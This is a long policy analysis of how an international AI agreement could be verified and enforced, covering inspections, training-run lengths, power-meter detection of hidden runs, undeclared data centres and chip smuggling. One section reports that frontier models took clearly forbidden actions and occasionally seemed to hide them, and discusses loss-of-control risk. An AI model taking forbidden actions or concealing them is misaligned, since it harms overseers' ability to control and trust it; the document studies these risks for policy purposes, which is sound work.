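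Random selection, however, suits data centres well. The workshop thought it worked best for spaces that look identical and serve the same purpose, such as storage bunkers, and rows of server racks fit that description. If a forbidden run occupies a share *f* of the racks and inspectors examine *n* of them at random, the chance that they miss it is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a run on 5 per cent of the racks, examining 59 lowers that chance to just under 5 per cent. The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise the run and that it is still going, but five days' warning gives the operator time to stop it.

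A training run might also be spread over several sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. The chemical weapons inspection procedure covers a single site inside one continuous boundary, so the accuser would have to identify several sites and request inspections of all of them at once.

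The same researchers describe one scheme that requires purpose-built verification hardware inside data centres and a jointly checked facility that can analyse sensitive records without exposing them. Inspectors arriving on short notice could then compare the operator's account with records the operator had been unable to alter. Without such equipment already in place, they would have three and a half days to try to reconstruct months of computation from whatever the operator had left them.

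### Continuous monitoring and the Uppsala data

The INF Treaty combined short-notice visits with permanent monitoring. For 13 years, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) opens its analysis with this example. The analysis covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015, drawn from Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements.

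In two-party treaties, the states inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more parties used inspectors from an international organisation 47 per cent of the time. These inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one state to check another. The IAEA, for example, leaves cameras and seals at nuclear sites and receives data from them. The test ban organisation has designed a network of 337 monitoring facilities.

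The Uppsala analysis concludes that an AI agreement should monitor computing continuously and keep on-site inspections as a backstop. This is plausible, but the ratio alone does not establish it, because the database records only what negotiators wrote into treaties. The reported results do not show that remote monitoring caught more violations or caught them sooner. Cameras and seals also suit nuclear material, which mostly stays in one place. The stronger argument for continuous monitoring is that five days' notice can leave enough time to destroy most of the evidence about a training run at a data centre, whereas a continuous record would already have preserved it.

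Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest a network that would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and voluntary reports from operators. The voluntary reports would reveal little about a government that meant to cheat. They also point out that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so the inspection rules would need constant revision, and that an inspectorate would struggle to hire. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

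Because challenge inspections have gone unused, they propose an automatic trigger. An anomaly in the computing data would prompt an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. They argue that states avoid accusing a country with a powerful patron. Under the chemical weapons rules, such a patron could hardly stop an inspection, since blocking one takes the votes of three quarters of the Council, but it could still shield the violator afterwards. A trigger would spare governments the political consequences of requesting an inspection, but it would produce some false alarms, and the parties would have to agree on its threshold before they knew what ordinary use looked like. The host could still refuse to let the inspectors in, as North Korea did, and the other governments would then have to decide how to respond.

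## How long an AI violation takes and when it cannot be undone

How long a violation takes determines whether five days of notice or five years of argument is too slow. An AI violation takes years for a government starting from nothing, but days for one that already has a finished model and the chips to run it.

### From building site to release

Construction takes longest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) estimates that building a one-gigawatt data centre, which uses as much power as roughly a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years. Individual projects range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI measures from the first visible land clearing until the whole site can draw a gigawatt, so developers may be training models in the first buildings well before the site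 reaches full power.

Smaller sites can be built much faster. xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be very impressive, according to Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. But a government that already has large data centres can skip construction by moving machines from permitted work to the forbidden run.

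The next step is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Epoch AI studied 38 large language models released after 2020 and found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. On that trend, runs would reach nearly nine months around May 2027, which implies roughly seven months for a leading model at the end of 2026. These figures are extrapolations because developers publish little about their latest runs. Berg and Ho assume 100 days in their projection of a national AI project.

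After pretraining, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. On a mid-sized model this can take from under a week to almost a month, and a developer can repeat it on the same pretrained model. This may help explain why new versions appear so quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, six weeks after GPT-5.4 (Goldman, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, 2026). A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *GPT5.5 released* considers whether pretraining ended only on 24 March, but doubts it because that would leave just 30 days for reinforcement learning, testing and release.

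Testing and release need not delay a violator. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, describes a 24-hour internal review before employees began using an early version widely on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, so for six weeks the company could use a model that outsiders had not seen. A government breaking an agreement would have no reason to announce its model and could skip the review.

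### The longest run worth doing

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) shows why training one model for years would be a mistake, even for a developer with enough money to do it. Chips and algorithms keep improving and budgets keep growing, so a rival who starts later can overtake a run that began too early.

Their argument begins with chips alone. A developer with a fixed budget has to finish by a deadline T and chooses a starting time S. Computing power per dollar grows at a yearly rate g_H, so the run performs this much computation for each dollar:

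F = H₀ × e^(g_H × S) × (T − S)

H₀ is the computing power that a dollar buys at the outset. A later start buys better chips but leaves less time to use them. F is largest where its derivative with respect to S equals zero:

g_H × (T − S) − 1 = 0, so T − S = 1 ÷ g_H

If algorithms improve at a rate g_A and spending grows at a rate g_I, waiting brings those gains too, and the rates add:

L = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_A + g_I)

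L is the longest useful run in years, and each g is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. If the growth factors are 1.37 for hardware, 3 for algorithms and 3.5 for spending, the values of g are 0.315, 1.099 and 1.253. Their sum is about 2.67, so L is 0.375 years, or 4.5 months. With Epoch AI's figures from November 2026, which are 1.49 for hardware and 3.5 for training costs, L falls slightly to 4.4 months. Sevilla and colleagues got 6.5 months using the rates known in 2022.

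The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain input. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold a year, but from the cost of running models rather than training them. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year for software as a whole, which includes better training data, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, gives a still higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, based on the cheapest model to reach each level of capability.

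The simple formula also assumes that the developer cannot add chips after the run has begun. Epoch AI thinks developers now can, so it leaves out spending growth, which gives a limit of 8.6 months. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a more exact version, in which new money buys new chips during the run but the algorithm stays fixed. Waiting for a bigger budget then helps less, though starting later still means that every chip runs a better algorithm. The table gives results for both versions, assuming that each year hardware improves by a factor of 1.49 and spending grows by a factor of 3.5.

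| Yearly improvement in software | Longest run, chips fixed at the start | Longest run, chips added along the way |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 3 times | 4.4 months | 6.1 months |
| 10 times | 3.0 months | 3.7 months |
| 50 times | 2.2 months | 2.5 months |

These are upper limits for a developer in open competition. Sevilla and colleagues expect their figures to be too high, because hardware failures and uncertainty about the future favour shorter runs. A violator also risks discovery and might stop sooner. If an agreement slowed progress in chips and algorithms and growth in spending everywhere, however, a secret project with few chips could gain from training for longer. Longer runs would also help enforcers. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* points out that they give researchers more time to examine a model during training.

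### How far models advance in eight months

To assess a violation, a government has to judge what the forbidden model can do, and in 2026 such a judgement could go out of date within months. In March the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test in which the player must work out the rules and aims of unfamiliar games without instructions. People could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

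According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 per cent in September on the test's standard setup, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes, and 99.9 per cent on a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. Rivals soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 per cent on 13 October and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent on 9 November. Developers often target well-known tests, so a jump this large need not mean an equal improvement in other abilities.

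The UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which models attack simulated computer networks, come closer to a military use. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Human professionals need about 20 hours for the same attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of these simulations. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and succeeded in 3 of 10 against an industrial control system that no model had beaten before, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

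On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models compromised the range, a hardened network, in every completed run, GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168. The conditions favoured the attacker because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, models went from a first partial success on a weakly defended network to complete success on a hard one in about eight months. In 2003 the IAEA took slightly longer than that to go from its first visit to Natanz to its full report.

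### Violations without a training run

An agreement that limits training could also miss an important kind of violation, in which a developer sets thousands of copies of an existing model to work on research. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or a century for one agent working continuously. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the 88 hours leave out part of the work.

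Research on AI itself would probably go more slowly than research in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof, while testing a new training method requires experiments that take chips and time. Still, AI agents could design and run many small experiments within days, each well below any FLOP threshold, and might find an algorithm that makes a later forbidden run much shorter.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from MIRI intended to close this gap. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require monitoring of those above 10²² FLOP, and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Interviews and whistleblowers would help to enforce the research ban, but they provide much weaker evidence than a count of chips,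 especially as the draft permits the continued use of existing models.

The time available to other states therefore depends on where the violator starts.

| Starting point | What the violator still has to do | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| An empty site | Build a gigawatt data centre and train the model | 1 to 4 years, plus the run |
| A working data centre | Pretrain the model and apply reinforcement learning | 3 to 9 months |
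| A pretrained model | Apply more reinforcement learning | Weeks |
| A finished model and enough chips | Start the copies and give them a task | Days |

### Training runs compared with past disputes

The next table divides the duration of each stage of the INF and Iran disputes by the length of a training run. It uses two lengths, 4.4 months from the simple formula with current growth rates and 8.6 months from Epoch AI's longer limit. The two totals come from the full dates, so they differ slightly from the sums of the rounded stages.

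| Dispute | Stage | Months | Runs of 4.4 months | Runs of 8.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | First flight test to briefing of Congress | About 42 | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| INF | Briefing of Congress to first private complaint | About 18 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| INF | Private complaint to public charge | 14 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| INF | Public charge to response plan | 40 | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| INF | Response plan to end of treaty | 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
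| INF | Whole dispute | About 132 | 30 | 15.3 |
| Iran | Exposure to first visit | 6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Iran | First visit to full report | 8.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Iran | Full report to noncompliance finding | 22.5 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Iran | Finding to report to the Security Council | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Iran | Report to Resolution 1696 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Iran | Resolution 1696 to first sanctions | 4.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
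| Iran | Whole period | 52 | 11.8 | 6.0 |

By the shorter estimate of a run's length, every stage of both disputes took at least as long as a complete run. By the longer estimate, four of the six stages in the Iran dispute would have ended before a run that started at the same time. An enforcement process for AI that moved as fast as the Security Council did in 2006 could therefore have finished one step before the run ended, but not the whole sequence.

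No developer would carry out thirty of the longest possible runs in a row, and the ratios leave out how much each model improves on the last. The computation that goes into leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In the 52 months between the exposure of Natanz and the first sanctions, Iran went from testing ten centrifuges in a cascade to running 328. Over the same length of time, the computation that goes into leading models would grow about a thousandfold at its current rate.

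### What a late response could still reverse

Stopping an unfinished training run does not erase the progress already saved. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, and Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview long before its announcement. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer can save the weights, together with the state of the optimiser that adjusts them, and resume on other hardware. If a government cuts the power, the violator loses the use of those chips and training stops, but it can continue from the last copy if it has another data centre. Stopping a run early is still much more useful than stopping it late, because a model that is a tenth of the way through training may be of little use to anyone.

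Once a model is trained, the violator can copy its weights in minutes. No inspector could prove that every copy was gone, so in that sense the violation is already permanent. But the weights are useless without chips to run them, and a project with thousands of agents needs many chips. Other states could still refuse the violator replacement parts, interrupt its electricity or demand that it shut down its data centres. A ban on selling it new chips would work slowly, because it would keep the chips it had.

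Publication removes most of these options. Once the weights are on the internet, the other parties can punish whoever released them but cannot collect the copies, and anyone with suitable hardware can use the model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that small models that run on consumer hardware match the performance of large frontier models within a year. The largest published models still need expensive servers, so governments could restrict the biggest uses for some time after a release.

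A better algorithm spreads even more easily than weights do, because a researcher can carry the idea to a new job. It also weakens any FLOP threshold. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a project needs a little over half as much after six months. At MIRI's rate of 60-fold a year, it needs about an eighth. Sanctions cannot make researchers forget a method, so the only remedy is to lower the thresholds and monitor smaller groups of chips.

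The harm may be smaller than those rates suggest. Ho suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better data and a few methods whose benefit grows with scale. In one experiment he describes, replacing an older model type with a transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A leaked method of that kind would help another large developer far more than a small group with a few hundred chips.

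Some results of a violation remain even if the violator loses both the model and the chips. If it has used its lead to break into another state's networks, copy its secrets or solve a problem in weapon design, switching off the data centre does not undo the result. The victim can repair its networks and change its plans, but this takes months. The attack itself may take hours, and the institute's tests in December suggest that it could be very cheap. The response window therefore closes when the violator first uses the model in one of these ways.

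Loss of control is the most extreme case. Scher and colleagues fear that an AI system far more capable than people could disempower humanity, and that nobody could recover from the first such failure. If they are right, no response after the event would help, and even the violator would lose. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Anthropic judged the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) to be very low for Mythos Preview, though higher than for its earlier models. It also reported rare cases in which its models took clearly forbidden actions and, even more rarely, seemed to hide them.

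The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after the 24-hour review, when employees were already using the model under monitoring. A dangerous system could therefore do harm inside the developer's own network before the developer understood or released it. An agreement meant to prevent this would have to stop the training run, because a response timed to the model's release would come too late.

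### Whether a short lead could be decisive

If none of these extreme outcomes follows, the damage depends on how much the violator can do with a few months' advantage. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States was about six months ahead of the nearest Chinese company. Epoch AI combines many tests into a capabilities index, on which the leading model's score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of 2024, so a six-month lead is about seven points. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 162. A seven-point lead is therefore a little less than twice the gap between those two models. That is an advantage, but hardly enough to dominate a rival.

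The argument that one developer could gain a decisive lead depends on AI progress speeding up. Once AI systems can do most AI research, better models would produce better research, which would produce still better models. Economists who model this loop use a parameter r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the one before, and a developer six months ahead could pull away from everyone else. Published estimates of r fall both above and below 1. Ho adds that some of them assume software improves only threefold a year, and would be too low if the true rate is nearer tenfold.

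There are also reasons to expect the loop to stall. If the most valuable methods show their benefits only at large scale, automated researchers would need ever larger training runs to find and use them, and the chips for those runs take years to manufacture and install. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of virtual researchers may be limited by how well people or machines can divide their work and combine the results. The Navier–Stokes result shows that 10,000 agents can already work together on one problem, but it does not show that they could do so in research that depends on slow and expensive experiments.

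Even a very capable model takes time to change what a state can do. Soldiers and officials have to learn to use it, factories have to build what it designs, and somebody has to check its work before lives depend on it. For example, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed a very demanding piece of code rose from about 2 per cent to about 8 per cent in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's analysis. These programmers have better access to OpenAI's models than almost anyone else, yet they still completed no such work on most days. Hacking is an exception, because software can attack other software without waiting for factories or training.

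A model can also lose its lead quickly. Google and Anthropic came within three points of GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score in about two months, so a lead may last no longer than one training run when rivals are competing. Open models were further behind. In October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.81 per cent and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.42 per cent, although these may not be the strongest open models. Under an agreement, however, the violator's rivals would have stopped training. The violator's model would stay ahead until they resumed and completed their own training run, which would take another three to nine months. Even Iklé's mildest response, restoring the balance, would therefore be slow.

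The opposing view is therefore strongest where governments can still deny the violator its chips. It holds for a finished model that needs a large data centre to be useful, but much less for a published model or an attack that has already succeeded. Governments also need to know which chips to act against. A violator that trained its model on undeclared chips could keep running it on them.

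## How long a hidden training run could go undetected

Before governments can take chips away from a violator, they must learn of the violation and find the chips. How long this takes depends mainly on where the violator trains its model. In a declared data centre with the right meters, inspectors might notice a forbidden run within a day. An undeclared data centre could stay hidden for years, and a small one perhaps indefinitely. However, a violator must first divert chips to a hidden site, which gives other governments another chance to notice. Nobody has measured how long it takes to detect a forbidden training run, so the evidence comes from simulations, hidden nuclear plants and chip smuggling.

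### A forbidden run in a declared data centre

In each training step, the chips compute at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. In a large run this cycle repeats about once a second, and the whole facility's power use rises and falls with it. Inference, in which a finished model answers users' requests, makes power use fluctuate without a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether inspectors could tell training from inference with a single meter that they owned and the operator could not tamper with.

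The study had no recordings from a real facility, so it used simulated ones. For training, it adapted a published model of power use built to study electricity grid stability, and for inference it used a new model. In each simulated data centre, one large job took 90 per cent of the peak power while eight small training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background. The task was to determine whether the large job was training or the inference that the operator had declared.

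The rhythm of training drifts, because one slow chip delays all the others and temperature affects their speed. A test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of runs without drift but only 23 per cent when the drift was moderate. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from passive sonar. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames, splits each frame into narrow frequency bands, and searches for the path through the bands with the highest score:

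V = (1 ÷ N) × max [ Σ Lⱼ(kⱼ) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the band that the path occupies in frame j. Lⱼ(kⱼ) is the logarithm of the ratio of the power in that band to the power in the median band of the same frame. The second sum subtracts one point for every band the path moves between frames. A training rhythm that drifts slowly scores well because the path can follow it while losing few points. Random fluctuations score badly because a path that followed them would lose more points by moving between bands than it gained.

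The researchers set the alarm to go off for only 1 per cent of recordings without a large training run. At that setting, it caught 96 to 100 per cent of undisguised runs, depending on the drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the alarm caught only a third of the runs.

They also tried eight ways for an operator to disguise a run. Most barely helped, but the most effective one hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. A real run lasts for weeks, however, so inspectors would have thousands of recordings, and the study combines them in a second test. For each recording, p is the share of 5,000 training-free recordings that score at least as high, and the test converts p into

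e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The test multiplies the recordings' e values together and sounds the alarm when the product passes 1,000. A recording with a p of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and an ordinary one with a p of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. In a data centre that is not training, e averages 1, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the inspectors watch. If two recordings in a row scored higher than all 5,000 recordings made without training, the alarm would sound after ten minutes.

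Against the most effective disguise, this test caught 44 per cent of runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. Of the 200 simulated runs, 25 left a trace too faint for the test to detect, however long monitoring continued. Against a somewhat weaker disguise, the test caught every run within six hours.

Disguising a run also requires more computation. In experiments on a model with 30 million weights, the operator needed 93 to 267 per cent more to reach the same result. On the same chips, a 93 per cent increase would lengthen a 4.4-month run to about 8.5 months, leaving more time for other evidence to appear. But leading models are far larger, and the increase may differ at their scale.

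Relying on a simulation is a weakness, especially for inference, because Kimpson and colleagues could not check that part of their model against measured data. Their false-alarm rate holds only if a real facility behaves like the simulated one. They also did not test combinations of disguises, or every disguise an operator might devise.

An alarm alone would not prove a violation. The meter detects a rhythm in power use, which other activity can produce too, such as large batches of inference or the chips' own power management. If the agreement allows training below a threshold, permitted runs will also set off the alarm, and the power signal is a poor guide to how much computation a run has used. The first warning could come after a few hours, but inspectors would still need logs or access to the machines to show that the run was forbidden.

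### A data centre that nobody declared

Meters only help at sites that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can no longer find a facility if it has fewer than about 10,000 H100e, which draw about 10 megawatts. Above that size, a data centre needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres. A program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

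Four of the eight proposals in their survey cap the compute for a training run, at limits ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues to 10²⁷ FLOP in two others. The table's last two columns show how long a site of each size would take to reach the lowest and highest of these limits, assuming each H100e performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

| Size of site | Power | What an observer outside could see | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
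|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | The same equipment, on a small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning, on something the size of a 12-metre container | 290 days | 790 years |

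A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be fairly hard to break secretly, because a violator would need a facility large enough to see. But a site that satellites tend to miss could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. The lower limit covers more of the dangerous models but is much harder to enforce against hidden chips.

Electricity records become less useful at the same point. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for analysts to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses each draw about 0.1 megawatts too.

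These findings assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they consider one at the top of that range difficult to conceal. They also put a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owned them. Much of the rest could probably be traced too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than researchers using public images.

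People involved in a hidden training run could also reveal it. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, any of whom might talk. They expect whistleblowers to come forward, because governments would probably sign such an agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. An exile group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which supports the idea that people reveal secret programmes, but by then Iran had been working on centrifuges for about 17 years.

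### How long hidden nuclear plants stayed hidden

Even if outsiders can find a hidden training site, they may not find it soon. The best records of how long detection takes concern secret nuclear plants, which, like training sites, need a building, special equipment and a good deal of power.

The United States, the United Kingdom and France revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom, on 25 September 2009, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*. Inspectors visited within a month. World Nuclear News' *Safeguards frustration* reports that they found a tunnel complex with equipment in place for up to 3,000 centrifuges but no nuclear material.

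Governments still disagreed about when the violation had begun. Iran said it had taken over the site and started building in the second half of 2007, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. The IAEA had satellite images of construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Brannan used commercial images in *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* to place the start between January 2006 and June 2007, and judged that the earlier tunnel entrances were probably not yet related to enrichment. The plant was therefore under construction for about two years before the public heard of it by Iran's account, or from two years and three months to three years and eight months by Brannan's.

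The detection lag was shorter than that, because the three governments must have known about the plant for some time before they announced it. They also found it before it was due to operate, since Iran did not plan to start it until 2011, according to ElBaradei's *Introductory Statement* to the IAEA Board (2009). Fordow shows that a detection lag of years can be tolerable when construction takes even longer.

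North Korea kept its enrichment plant at Yongbyon hidden until it chose to reveal it. On 12 November 2010, it showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker and two colleagues a recently completed facility with 2,000 centrifuges, as Hecker describes in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*. He had expected a "couple of dozen", according to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (2010).

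The building stood in one of the most closely watched nuclear complexes in the world. Satellites had photographed it in June 2009, before North Korea converted it, so the conversion and installation took at most 17 months. North Korea had announced an enrichment programme that June and declared three months later that the experimental phase was over. "No one believed us when we announced this in 2009," an official told the visitors, according to the slides for Hecker's *Return trip to North Korea* (2010). Governments knew the programme existed, and the United States had raised it as early as October 2002, but they apparently did not know that this building housed it or how large it had become.

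A second plant may have stayed hidden longer. *North Korea from 30000 feet*, a later analysis of satellite images, infers from the speed of construction at Yongbyon that North Korea must have had a smaller pilot plant elsewhere that it never disclosed. That plant had still not been found at the time of the analysis, so no one can give a detection lag for it.

All such comparisons underestimate the detection lag, because the lag is known only for plants that somebody found. An average of known lags leaves out the best-hidden sites.

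### Chips diverted before a project begins

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement took effect. A violator would therefore want to divert its chips before then. American export controls on advanced AI chips, in force since October 2022, are a test of how quickly outsiders notice diverted chips.

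Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, a range that covers 90 per cent of the simulated outcomes. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI reached this range in two ways. It first used indictments and press reports, which together allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted or went missing. It lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for smuggling that nobody noticed. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of vendors in China, where selling these chips is legal, by the number of chips each may have sold. It put the number of vendors at between 38 and 150 in 2024, and added an allowance for chips that buyers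 imported without a vendor.

| Estimate | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| From chips leaving legal channels | 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From chips on sale in China | 700,000 H100e | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two estimates agree fairly well, but both rest on thin evidence. Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of hardware to a front company. The other is based on a press report that the Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could count in its data centres. No court had ruled on most of the allegations when Epoch AI made its estimate.

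The most important input is the share of chip smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 per cent, influenced by estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10 to 80 per cent in the text but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. No one has measured this rate for chips. Estimates by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk are similar but add little independent support, because ChinaTalk built on the center's figures and Epoch AI modelled its market estimate on the center's method.

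There is even less evidence on timing. The Supermicro case is the only one involving a large quantity of chips that has both a known shipment date and a charge. Prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and they had brought the case by late April 2026, so at most about a year passed. Officials had grounds for suspicion earlier, because the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment. Detecting these shipments therefore took less than a year, but the chips had already gone by then.

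Smaller shipments can take longer to become public. The research group C4ADS (2026) searched Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It published these findings in September 2026, eight months to more than three and a half years after the chips moved. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, so those purchases became public within about 14 months. Intelligence agencies may have known of some of these cases sooner.

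Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illegal trades because catching one smuggler often reveals years of earlier deals. Investigators may eventually learn how many chips were smuggled, but only after the buyers have received them.

An AI agreement could make hidden chips easier to detect than they have been under export controls. Under those controls, the Chinese government has no duty to report what its companies buy, and sellers there can advertise openly. A government that had promised to declare its chips would also have to keep any hidden stock out of its own companies' records. But a state that organised the diversion itself could use its customs service and police to protect it, which most smugglers cannot do.

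### How much computing a covert project could hold

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project describes an agreement between the United States and China that would put nearly all AI chips in jointly audited data centres. The group estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could hold between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China prepares for a year before the agreement begins and diverts chips competently, and that the United States enforces the rules competently.

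The scenario assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so even these small percentages amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100e. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has 500,000. At the speed used above, those chips could reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest limit in the proposals, in about 58 days.

The group nevertheless expects a covert project to advance slowly, because progress in AI research depends heavily on computing power and the project would have little of it. A member of the team wrote in a forum discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the agreement. The same person gave the project about a 10 per cent chance of developing AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and the agreement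 itself about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or badly weakening by then.

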